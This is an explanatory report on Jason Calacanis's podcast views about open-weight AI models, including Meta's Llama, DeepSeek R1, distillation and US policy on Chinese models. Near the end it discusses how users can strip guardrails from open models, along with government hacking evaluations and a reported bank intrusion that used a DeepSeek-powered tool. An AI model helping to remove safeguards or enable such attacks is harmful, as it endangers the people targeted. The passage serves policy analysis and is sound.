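# Jason Calacanis on Open-Source AI Models, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek

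## What are open models, and what did Calacanis say about Meta's Llama?

Jason Calacanis is an American investor in early-stage start-ups who also hosts two podcasts about technology and business. He sold his blogs to the internet company AOL in the 2000s, now runs a fund called LAUNCH, and wrote *Angel*, a book on start-up investing. On *This Week in Startups*, he interviews founders and discusses the news with a changing set of guests. On *All-In*, he moderates a weekly conversation with three friends: Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive who became a venture capitalist; David Sacks, an investor who went to work at the White House in 2025; and David Friedberg, who runs the genetics company Ohalo.

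Since 2023, Calacanis has repeatedly discussed AI models that anyone can download. For the first two years, he mostly talked about Llama, the family of language models that Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave away.

### Weights, licences and distillation

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. They set how strongly each part of the network responds to the parts before it, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. The largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion of them. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to This Week in Startups' *Meta released Llama 3.1; is Zuck locking in?* (2024). Anyone who has the trained weights can run the model without repeating the training.

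If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight. Users can run it on their own machines, keep confidential data inside the company, retrain it on their own documents, and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, the weights stay with the developer or a licensed host. The customer sends a request over the internet and gets an answer, at a price and under rules that the developer can change.

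Some open models are too large to run on a laptop. At two bytes per number, the largest Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes, so many users rent access from a hosting company. Developers also lose some control over a model when they release it openly. Users can train away its guardrails (the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests), and the developer cannot recall copies. Hays (2024), in *The debate over open versus closed AI models is ‘ridiculous’*, noted reports that Chinese researchers had used Llama to build a model for military use. Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, did not address the safety question when asked.

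On the podcasts, "open source" usually means any open-weight model. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. Finalised in late 2024, it requires developers to supply the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a comparable system, and to let people use the result for any purpose. Llama fell short of both requirements. Meta released the parameters but, according to Axios (2026), not all of the data, code and processes needed to reproduce the models from scratch. Meta also excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users from the free licence, a restriction that came up in an episode of Calacanis's show summarised in Recall's *AI Demos* (2024).

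Much of the later argument about open models concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer gives the stronger model, the teacher, a large set of prompts, such as maths problems and coding tasks, and filters out bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works. The developer then trains the weaker model, the student, on the remaining pairs of prompt and answer. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's token more likely. In symbols, training minimises −Σ log q(yₜ), where yₜ is the teacher's token at position t and q(yₜ) is the probability the student assigned to it, given the prompt and the answer so far.

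A developer who has the teacher's weights can also see the probability p that the teacher gave to every token, including the ones it did not choose. They can then train the student to match all of these probabilities by minimising Σ p log(p/q), where q is the student's probability for the same token. The probabilities of the unchosen tokens help the student learn more from each example. With a closed teacher, the developer usually has only the text, but that is often enough, which is why the makers of closed models object to distillation. Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, an interview with one of Meta's Llama leads, recommended distillation to founders as a way to improve their models without a massive training run.

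### What Calacanis said about Llama, 2023 to 2025

Nearly all of Calacanis's remarks on Llama come from unscripted talk, and most of the written record is machine-generated. Automatic transcripts often omit speaker names or replace them with numbers. One transcript of All-In's *IPOs and SPACs are Back, Mag 7 Showdown, Zuck on Tilt*, from June 2025, labels Calacanis "Speaker 0" and misspells his surname as "Calacan" and Meta as "Meh". Automatic summaries are worse. Recall's *AI Demos and News* (2024) lists Google's PaLM 2 among open-source models, though Google never published its weights. Some attributions are much more certain than others, so it is safer to check quotations against a second transcript or the recording.

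Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and commercial use. According to Fortune (2024), the company was deadlocked over the decision until its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, broke the deadlock himself. No reaction from Calacanis to that release has turned up. The earliest discussion traced so far is from 10 October 2023, when the venture capitalist Bill Gurley and the entrepreneur Sunny Madra joined him for This Week in Startups' *Bill Gurley and Sunny Madra talk open-source vs. proprietary AI* (2023). Gurley probably favoured open source in that discussion, since a few weeks earlier Fortune (2023) had reported him praising open-source AI and warning of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. The same article noted that venture capitalists might gain if the start-ups they fund can challenge the leaders, and that applies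 to Calacanis as well.

Calacanis's own arguments that day are unknown because the published chapter list gives only topics, including the "friends and foes of open-source AI" and how companies choose between open and closed models. The list also shows that he and Madra tried Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp, a product that became central to his view of Llama six months later.

Llama 3 came out in April 2024, and Calacanis discussed it on three shows in a week. On 20 April he and Madra talked about Meta's new assistant page, which needed no login and looked like the original Google home page. According to Recall's summary, the argument was that Meta could threaten Google's advertising revenue by combining people's searches with what it already knew about their tastes, and that even 10% of the search market might change the industry. The show gave the model an A and gave Meta an A+ for planning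 to put it in all its apps. The summary also describes open-sourcing as Meta's way to catch up, an idea Calacanis later put in his own words.

Five days later the two men asked whether anyone should trust Facebook as a business partner. One argued that Facebook had encouraged businesses to build pages on its platform and then cut the pages' visibility, so the businesses lost what they had invested. The other defended Facebook by pointing to the software and designs it had given away, including PyTorch, a toolkit widely used by AI researchers. I don't recall which man took which side, but the worry is natural for someone who funds companies that might build on Llama.

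The hosts of *All-In* discussed the subject on 26 April, in a chapter titled "Meta goes scorched earth in AI" (All-In, 2024). The title refers to Palihapitiya's explanation of why Meta would give away something so expensive. Meta earns its money from advertising in its apps and does not need to sell models. If it released a model nearly as good as the best closed ones, the price that anyone could charge for a model would fall towards zero. Venture capital firms would then stop putting hundreds of millions of dollars into companies that train models, and Meta would face fewer rivals. It would still have billions of users, whose clicks, comments and likes it could use to improve its own systems, an advantage the other companies lack. According to an automatic outline by TubeGraph, the hosts also compared Meta's strategy to Android, the phone operating system that Google gave away so that nobody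 else's closed system could shut out its services.

There was some evidence for this at the time. Llama 3 had reached the top two on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Groq, a chip company that also hosts models, had Llama 3 running for its customers within 14 hours of the announcement. But Palihapitiya was not neutral about Groq. He had been its lead investor since 2017, as This Week in Startups' *2026 Starts with a bang* (2026) mentions, and in the same conversation he criticised Meta for spending so heavily on Nvidia's chips for a job that Groq's chips also do.

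Calacanis seems to have accepted the point about prices, but he added that the others were missing the consumer product. Meta was about to put something close to a modern search engine in front of three billion people, and it might take 10% of the search market. The summaries of the episode don't identify who made this argument. This report attributes it to Calacanis partly because the same 10% figure had come up on *This Week in Startups* six days earlier, and he is the only host the two shows share.

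By December 2024 Meta was reporting about 600 million monthly users for its assistant, which fits what Calacanis said about reach. But Hays cautioned that nobody outside Meta could tell how many of them had sought out the AI and how many had simply used the search bar in Instagram or WhatsApp. The scorched-earth argument has held up less well. Palihapitiya told Axios in June 2026 that Facebook had "completely fumbled" its chance to lead in AI. Closed models had evidently not become worthless, since he described OpenAI and Anthropic as dominant in closed American models, a position he counted among the industry's three winning ones.

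Calacanis's firmest statement on Llama was about Llama 3.1. The official page for a clip of 25 July 2024 quotes him as saying, "When you're behind, you open-source; when you're ahead, you go proprietary." Palihapitiya had described a company using free models to destroy a market, whereas Calacanis described one that gives its work away because it is behind and will presumably stop once it is ahead. In that sentence he addressed only the company's motive, not whether free models are good for anyone else.

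The record for 2025 is thinner. Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April. *Meta's Llama drama and how Trump's tariffs could hit moonshot projects*, by Azevedo, Kell and colleagues, describes the response as mostly shrugs, along with accusations that Meta had tampered with benchmark results. Calacanis's reaction to the launch remains to be traced. At the end of that month, his show discussed Meta's plan to offer Llama as a hosted service through the chip companies Groq and Cerebras. The producers' description of the episode, This Week in Startups' *Bittensor’s Rise, Meta’s Llama Goes Cloud, & AI Now Writes Your Code* (2025), raises the idea of a future competitor to Amazon's cloud business, but this should not be attributed to Calacanis as a forecast. The plan involved a trade-off, which Zuckerberg discussed in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*: selling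 access to Llama would help pay for its training but would tie up chips that Meta could use itself.

In June, Calacanis opened the *All-In* discussion of Zuckerberg's hiring spree by saying Zuckerberg was "tilted", a poker term for a player whose frustration has begun to affect his bets. He cited reports that Zuckerberg was angry about falling behind. Palihapitiya called Meta's model quality "meh" and blamed its training on standard Nvidia hardware, whereas Google and others designed models and chips together. Asked to name the two most likely winners over five years, Calacanis chose Google and Elon Musk's companies.

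### Meta's retreat and return

In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that open source was necessary for a good AI future and would keep power out of the hands of a few companies (Fortune, 2025). On 30 July 2025 he published a shorter and more guarded statement, a change reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025). He wrote that Meta would now have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) brought new risks. No comment by Calacanis from that time has been found either.

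The episode doesn't fit his rule well. He had said in June that Meta was behind, and under his rule a company that is behind will open up, but Meta became more guarded within weeks. The rule could still hold if Zuckerberg, having just spent billions of dollars on researchers, expected to be ahead soon. Alternatively, safety may have been the real reason, as Meta said. In either case, being behind did not by itself determine how open Meta would be.

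Meta returned to open models a year later. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay of 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon". He opposed restrictions on foreign open models and defended distillation on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. This Week in Startups' *Zuck’s AI manifesto is a data center PR masterclass* (2026) noted that Meta released a new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, alongside the essay and promised an open-weight version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2.

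This time Calacanis did comment, the next day and at length. In the transcript attached to This Week in Startups' *Meta's Vision for AI* (2026), he is the unlabelled speaker who answers when his co-host says "Jason". He repeats his 2024 line almost word for word: "when you're behind, you go open. When you're ahead, you go closed." He now adds examples, saying that Facebook and Instagram, where Meta leads, are "black boxes" that outside developers cannot search or build on, and that Apple locked down the iPhone while Google, which was behind, opened Android. He also said the essay echoed OpenAI's founding argument that the technology was too powerful for one person to control. He called all this "extremely convenient" for a company in Meta's position.

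Calacanis did not mean this as a condemnation. He found the essay well written and thoughtful, though critics derided it as fantastical, according to Fortune (2026). He read it partly as a bargain with the public, in which Meta offers everyone an agent and a tutor and asks to build its data centres in return. A second transcript of the episode, from This Week in Startups, identifies him by name as the speaker who called this "the best version of Zuckerberg I've seen in his career". He was most impressed by a passage on biological and chemical weapons, where Zuckerberg proposed controlling the physical materials because knowledge would be harder to contain. Calacanis said he had not heard the idea from anyone else.

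## How did he react to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025?

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose founder also founded a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025, six months after Calacanis said that companies open-source when they are behind. It gave away the model, which roughly matched OpenAI's best. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. Calacanis discussed DeepSeek on both of his shows that week, and on *All-In* he firmly supported the release, although he thought DeepSeek had stolen some of what went into it.

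### The release and the $6 million figure

R1 is a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before answering. Until then, OpenAI's o1 had been the only such model on the market, according to Stratechery. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, an ordinary language model it had released in December. For a trial version called R1-Zero, it gave V3 questions in maths, coding and logic, had the model produce several answers to each, and rewarded those that were correct and properly laid out. The model's first-attempt score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added worked examples and further rounds of training to make R1.

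Like Llama, R1 is open-weight but not strictly open-source, because DeepSeek did not release the training data. Sacks estimated that DeepSeek's hosted service cost about a twentieth of what OpenAI charged.

The famous cost figure of $5.576 million is for V3. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and it assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. It said the figure left out earlier research, trial runs and data. Stratechery found the number plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. On Stratechery's figures, processing all 14.8 trillion training tokens would take about 0.7 million chip-hours at the chips' theoretical top speed. Real training is much slower, so 2.8 million hours is believable.

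Investors heard the number without most of these qualifications, as a story that a Chinese start-up had matched OpenAI for $6 million. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, which Calacanis told his listeners was the largest one-day dollar loss in stock market history. Fortune (2025) wrote that the reasoning behind venture capital investment in AI, that progress required huge numbers of engineers and chips, suddenly looked doubtful.

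His first full episode on the subject was This Week in Startups' *DeepSeek Rattles Markets + SailPoint's Going Public… again?* (2025), dated 28 January. The producers' description repeats the loose cost figure, calling DeepSeek "a $6M open-source AI model from China". According to the show's timestamps, Calacanis and his co-host, Alex Wilhelm, discussed Nvidia's fall, then the benefits of cheaper AI for start-ups, privacy, and China's influence. These topics show what interested him, but not what he concluded. The next day's episode, This Week in Startups' *Boom Supersonic's Milestones, OpenAI Ethics, and Startup Tools* (2025), turned to the accusation that OpenAI had itself taken other people's content.

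That accusation was central to what he said on the All-In episode *DeepSeek Panic, US vs China, OpenAI $40B?, and Doge Delivers*, published on 31 January. The guest was Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber, and Sacks, the White House's new adviser on AI, joined for the first part. The machine transcript is poor (it once gives Altman's name as "Sam Walton"), but Calacanis's position is clear enough to reconstruct.

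### The case against OpenAI

Calacanis had "zero sympathy" for OpenAI and called the release of R1 Altman's "comeuppance". OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that shared its research, as Goldman (2025) recalled that week in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*. Calacanis said Altman was supposed to be building open-source AI but had turned OpenAI into a closed company. He added that OpenAI had trained its models on other people's work without permission, for which The New York Times was suing it. Now a Chinese company had released the kind of model that OpenAI kept to itself, which he said gave Altman "a real competitor on the original mission". He also said that openness was "better for humanity".

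Calacanis's claims about OpenAI support his point about sympathy, because a company that broke a promise to share and used other people's work without asking is in a weak position to complain when someone does the same to it. But those claims don't show that the release was better for humanity, which depends on what people do with a free reasoning model. He needed a separate reason for that, and the only one he gave in the episode was economic.

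He also overstated the facts when he said OpenAI had been "caught red handed", because the newspaper's lawsuit was still undecided. Friedberg partly agreed, and brought up Scarlett Johansson's complaint that OpenAI had imitated her voice and the question of whether it had trained video models on YouTube. 404 Media made the same joke as Calacanis in its headline, *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole*.

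### Where the money would go

Friedberg asked where someone starting a company that day should try to build value, given that a model this good was free. Palihapitiya said he would first build a "shim", a layer of software that lets a company swap one model for another without rewriting its product. Calacanis interrupted to say the answer was the application layer, the products built on top of the models.

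Calacanis began with a remark by the investor Gavin Baker, an earlier guest, that a large language model is the fastest-depreciating asset in the world. He said R1 had proved Baker right, because DeepSeek was giving away something OpenAI had only recently begun to sell. He expected the same to happen to other models. A second transcription, by All-In Predictions (2025), has him saying, "They're all going to be open source. They're all going to be commoditized." He argued that once models were interchangeable, nobody could charge much for one, and the profit would go to whoever used them best. He compared models to storage, on which YouTube was built, and to GPS, on which Uber was built, and said a founder would rather own YouTube than a storage company. He also expected opportunities in robots, and he thought all this was "for the best of humanity".

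His view makes sense for a seed investor. The companies Calacanis funds mostly buy AI rather than train it, so a free model cuts their costs. He had also invested early in Uber, whose co-founder was sitting in on the conversation. He stood to gain the most financially from the future he predicted, though that doesn't make him wrong.

The comparisons are weaker than they first appear. He conceded that storage and GPS chips are "both decent businesses", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that models are "not worth anything", since a cheap input can still be profitable to make. GPS is free to Uber because the American government pays for the satellites. If models earn nothing, someone still has to pay to train the next one, and he did not say who. Stratechery saw the same problem in distillation, which leaves the leading companies paying the whole cost of advancing the technology while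 everyone else benefits for free.

Later in the episode he made a suggestion that is in tension with his own forecast. Friedberg had wondered whether huge data centres would give any company a lasting lead. Calacanis thought that more chips would eventually stop helping and that the real advantage would come from owning content. The smart move, he said, would be to buy Reddit, Quora, The New York Times, The Washington Post and Disney, refuse to let anyone else train on their material, and sue those who did, "like a patent troll". The owner would then have the best and most proprietary model. But if exclusive data can produce the best model, models won't all be interchangeable, and they certainly won't all be open. The two ideas are compatible only if he meant that general-purpose models would become cheap while a few specialised ones stayed valuable, a distinction he didn't draw.

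Calacanis was still advising founders to switch in June 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Don’t Trust OpenAI, “This Is Your Final Warning”* (2026), he told them to get off the frontier models, move to open-source ones, and own their content and data. He predicted that this shift would define 2027 for start-ups. In January 2025 he had talked as if the market would make the change for founders, but by June 2026 he was urging them to make it themselves.

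### Who should control AI

Sacks thought Silicon Valley was being naive about DeepSeek. He rejected the idea that a plucky upstart was doing the community a favour "out of the goodness of its heart". He said DeepSeek was a Chinese company trying to catch up, and that open source makes sense for anyone who is behind and wants to undercut the leaders. Calacanis had already made the same argument about Meta.

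Calacanis did not dispute it, replying, "It could be both." He said DeepSeek might be trying to undercut the American leaders, but that many people also sincerely believed in open source and thought nobody should control AI, "certainly not Sam Altman". He was describing what other people believed. It is fair to count the view as his too, given what he had said about Altman a few minutes earlier, though he never argued for it at length.

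The implied argument is that AI will be important enough to give whoever controls it a great deal of power. Open weights keep that power from resting with one company, because the developer can't take them back. His answer to Sacks works up to a point, because a company can release a model for selfish reasons and still leave everyone else less dependent on OpenAI.

His reply did not mention that DeepSeek still chose the training data and decided what its own service would show. During the episode Palihapitiya played a clip in which someone asked R1 which real states behave like the one in Orwell's *1984*. An answer that included China began to appear and then vanished. Palihapitiya took this as a sign of distillation, but a filter on DeepSeek's service is a simpler explanation. Other companies could host the weights without such a filter, and Microsoft was already offering its own copy, but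 it was harder for them to find out what DeepSeek had trained into the model.

### Theft and copyright

Calacanis was suspicious of DeepSeek from the start of the episode. Introducing the story, he stressed that the $6 million figure was only the company's claim. In the transcript, he then says "you can trust claims coming out of China", but he must have said "can't" or been sarcastic, because he went on to ask whether DeepSeek had really done it. When Sacks questioned DeepSeek's generosity, Calacanis cut in with "They stole it."

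There was some evidence for the charge. OpenAI had told the Financial Times that it had found signs of DeepSeek using its models to train a competitor. Sacks added that when people asked V3 which model it was, five out of eight answers named ChatGPT. He said DeepSeek might have collected ChatGPT's answers from public web pages, which wouldn't break OpenAI's terms, or violated those terms by extracting the answers in bulk through OpenAI's paid service. He said he couldn't prove which had happened, though he knew what most people in the industry believed. Kalanick doubted that anyone could make so many requests without OpenAI noticing, and he thought DeepSeek's paper read like the work of people who had invented something. Stratechery said nobody knew that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but it would be odd if DeepSeek hadn't.

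If Calacanis was right about the theft, he could still be glad of the result without contradicting himself, because a stolen thing can be useful. His forecast is harder to defend. If R1 was good partly because DeepSeek had copied from an expensive closed model, then open models depend on somebody continuing to build expensive closed ones. If closed models all became worthless, the open ones would have nothing left to copy.

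Calacanis, a former publisher, takes authors' copyright seriously. When Kalanick teased him for being "an old school copyright guy", he answered that he believed in artists and their right to their content. He then mentioned that HarperCollins, which publishes his book *Angel*, had agreed a deal with Microsoft that would pay him $2,500 for three years' use of the book in AI. He planned to accept, mainly to encourage proper licensing.

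Someone with those principles might be expected to object to DeepSeek as well. If it trained on ChatGPT's output, it used a model that OpenAI had built partly from books and newspapers, without benefiting their authors. Calacanis seems to have been applying something like the old legal idea that a person with unclean hands can't ask a court for help. OpenAI took from others, so it had lost the right to complain. That explains his lack of sympathy, but it doesn't make DeepSeek's conduct acceptable or help the writers he wanted to protect.

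He did not apply even that idea consistently. Earlier in the conversation he had criticised Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, for hosting R1. He said that if R1 contained stolen intellectual property, Altman should be able to call Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and ask him not to promote it to customers at a lower price. So he thought Microsoft, at least, owed OpenAI loyalty over property that he would soon say OpenAI deserved to lose.

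Calacanis described both copying a novel and breaking a company's terms of service as stealing. These are different wrongs, and a person can care much more about the first, but he did not use that possible defense.

### What Sacks disputed, and what came out later

Sacks agreed that R1 was a surprise. A few weeks earlier, he said, most people in the industry would have put China six to twelve months behind in AI, and now they might say three to six. But he thought commentators were wrong about the cost, because they were comparing DeepSeek's final training run with everything American companies had spent, including hardware. A comparable American run, he said, had cost tens of millions of dollars nine or ten months earlier. He also cited an estimate by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek and its sister hedge fund had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which would cost more than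 $1 billion. Calacanis accepted the distinction and suggested that the billion-dollar figure for American companies might include years of hardware purchases.

Palihapitiya was less sure that anyone could settle the question from outside. He said that an analyst who is optimistic about Nvidia wants the low figure to be false, while a company with a cheap alternative wants it to be true. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had an interest too. TWiST Ticker's *Nice AI model you got there. Can I borrow (from) it?*, a newsletter from Calacanis's show, reported Amodei's view that V3 was an "expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" and had not changed the economics of AI. The newsletter found this fairly persuasive. It added DeepSeek to the show's list of notable start-ups and kept OpenAI and Anthropic, which it did not yet consider obsolete.

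In a September 2025 paper on R1 in the journal *Nature*, DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 cost about $294,000. Adding the cost of V3's final training run brings the total to a little under $5.9 million, so the headline figure of $6 million was nearly right for the two final stages together. Sacks's objection still stands, because the total leaves out the chips, salaries and failed experiments. DeepSeek also said in the paper that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's output, but it acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is close to Sacks's innocent explanation of distillation, but it is DeepSeek's own account, and Calacanis would presumably trust it no more than he trusted the $6 million figure.

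Sacks's other objection was to the idea that models would become worthless. R1 was comparable to o1, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier after months of training, and OpenAI had since moved on to o3, a stronger model. He called DeepSeek a good "fast follower", but it had not reached the frontier, and the leading companies now had strong reasons to make copying harder. He thought it was too early to say that being first brought no reward. Altman publicly took a similar position, calling R1 "a very good model" and saying OpenAI would keep producing better ones, though with a smaller lead than before (Fortune, 2025).

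A four-month lead can be worth a lot if customers will pay for the best model available, but Calacanis's forecast depended on most of them finding a model from a few months earlier good enough. He didn't state this assumption on the show. When Sacks finished making the point, Calacanis asked whether anyone had more questions before they let him go back to work.

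## How does he weigh competition with China against misuse?

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was cheaper than the best American models and almost as good. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling it from Anthropic's closed model Fable, and officials began discussing a ban on Chinese open models. Calacanis had raised such a ban as a hypothetical some weeks earlier. His remarks on the subject are mostly about China, and he has said very little about the harm people might do with an open model.

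### What the government considered and what it did

Officials had considered four ways to restrict these models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. It also drafted rules that treated the models as a supply-chain risk. The White House considered requiring American companies that hosted Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four measures, but some of them had left by the time Kimi K3 came out.

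In July, the administration's public position stopped short of a ban. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation but called covert copying on an industrial scale "unacceptable". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened companies that engaged in such copying with sanctions and Entity List designations. This gave the government a reason to punish Moonshot without objecting to open models in general. The White House's framework for reviewing new models, completed by early August, is voluntary and applies to closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them.

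By mid-October, the US government had still not barred companies from using Chinese open-weight models or put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, Zhou found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). It had restricted its own use instead. A Homeland Security order from late July, published on 19 October, requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and anything other companies have built with them, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026).

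Congress may go further. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, said his bill would bar federal systems from using any model from a foreign adversary. The Senate's draft defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese developers, or models derived from theirs.

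These rules affect the founders Calacanis advises, whom he had told in June to leave the frontier models for open-source ones. A start-up that does so with DeepSeek can no longer sell the resulting product to a civilian agency. It could choose an American open model, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with Moolenaar's committee on 20 November, found none that was competitive at the price and performance companies want. For now, founders who follow his advice will often end up using Chinese models. This may change, since Reflection AI, an American start-up backed by Nvidia, released its first open-weight model in October.

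### What Calacanis said about China

When the dispute broke out in July, Calacanis asked how Xi Jinping, China's leader, would respond to such a provocative step. He also noted the ethical complaint that the Chinese companies covertly broke the terms on which American companies sell access to their models. Neither remark makes clear whether he would support a ban. The question about Xi suggests that he saw a diplomatic drawback, but moderators ask such questions to get other people talking. He may well share the ethical complaint, since he said of DeepSeek in January 2025 that "they stole it". But he could think Moonshot cheated and still want Americans to be free to use its model, which was roughly his attitude to R1.

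American officials had been asking the same question about Xi. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that, as of June, a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration had held back to avoid friction with Beijing. China answered the later accusations only with angry statements. Its commerce ministry said the distillation charge lacked evidence and was a double standard, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The foreign ministry protested against the DeepSeek order and promised to defend Chinese companies. Those were responses to threats and to a restriction on government use, so they are a poor guide to how Xi would respond to a full ban.

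China might also restrict the models itself. In October Beijing proposed limits on exporting certain advanced AI models. Some Chinese developers have also changed their licences so that large commercial users must negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Calacanis's own rule is that companies go closed once they are ahead, which would make such restrictions more likely as the Chinese companies catch up. If he is right, founders who rely on free Chinese models could lose access to new versions even if Washington does nothing, though they could keep running versions they have already downloaded.

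In his other remark on China policy, on the January 2025 *All-In* episode about DeepSeek, he asked whether tighter controls on chip exports were futile. The question was natural at the time because DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with earlier American controls.

The evidence since then suggests that controls can slow Chinese developers but don't stop them. On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, which had let them use Nvidia's processors without importing them (BIS, 2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model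 development* (2026). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model in November but may not do so until 2027.

These were forecasts about a week-old rule, and chips were only part of the reason for Z.ai's delay. Better defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed, according to the same article. Zhou reports that Anthropic says it has cut the amount of reasoning text outsiders can extract from its models by 90 to 99%. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design, which it says matches models up to four times the size. Efficiency gains of this kind presumably prompted Calacanis's question.

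Export controls can only delay future models. They don't affect weights people have already downloaded, and the misuse argument is mainly about those.

### What he has said about misuse

Calacanis has had many chances to address misuse. In spring 2023 the *All-In* hosts discussed autonomous agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without supervision. In 2024 the technology industry argued over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, until the governor vetoed it. An April 2026 episode covered Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from general release because it was so good at hacking. A segment on 29 May 2026 covered a possible open-source crackdown, and the 17 July episode included talk of an industry self-regulatory body.

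No direct statement by Calacanis about the misuse of open weights has turned up in these sources. He may have made one, since the transcripts often don't name the speaker and, as moderator, he spends much of his time drawing out others. But he has talked at length about why companies open their models, what will happen to prices, who will control AI and who copied whom. If misuse worried him as much as those subjects, he would probably have said more about it.

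Calacanis came closest to weighing competition with China against misuse in August 2026, when he praised Zuckerberg's proposal to guard against biological and chemical weapons by controlling the physical materials. The proposal is a serious answer to one kind of misuse, because someone who gets instructions for a weapon from an open model still needs ingredients and equipment, which suppliers can refuse to sell. But it doesn't help with cyberattacks, where the evidence about Chinese open models is strongest, because a hacker needs only a computer and an internet connection.

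The gap also weakens his claim in January 2025 that openness was "better for humanity", since he counted the savings but not the harm.

### How dangerous the models are

A company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse, ban the people responsible, and restrict the model's most dangerous abilities to customers it has checked. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their best hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The developer of an open model can do none of this, and users can remove the guardrails. How much this matters depends on what the model can do and how far attackers could get without it.

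Government testers in the United States and Britain measured this in 2026. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking abilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, and called GLM-5.2's safeguards and security "mixed". Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer exercises in which a model has to carry an attack through many steps. AISI concluded that the best open model was four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months in earlier tests.

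Kimi K3 came out a month later and did better than GLM-5.2. CAISI reported that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. But a joint American and British evaluation on 23 July placed its hacking abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. So Kimi K3, which set off the talk of a ban, was not a strong example of the danger, at least in terms of skill. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points to the model's lack of guardrails as a separate worry.

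The stronger example came in August, when Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. In September an American AI company reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous to release. The House Homeland Security Committee described this finding and estimated that removing such a model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

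There has been at least one serious case of misuse. Over several days in late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committee cited, the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals can use these models effectively, but it doesn't show how much the DeepSeek model helped, because a skilled attacker might have succeeded with something else.

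The House committees have an interest in making Chinese models look threatening, and American AI companies would gain from losing cheap rivals. But the government testers' results and Z.ai's own decision to delay a release also suggest that the models pose a threat. Z.ai seems to have little to gain by exaggerating the danger, except perhaps publicity for its model's skill.

### Would a ban reduce the harm?

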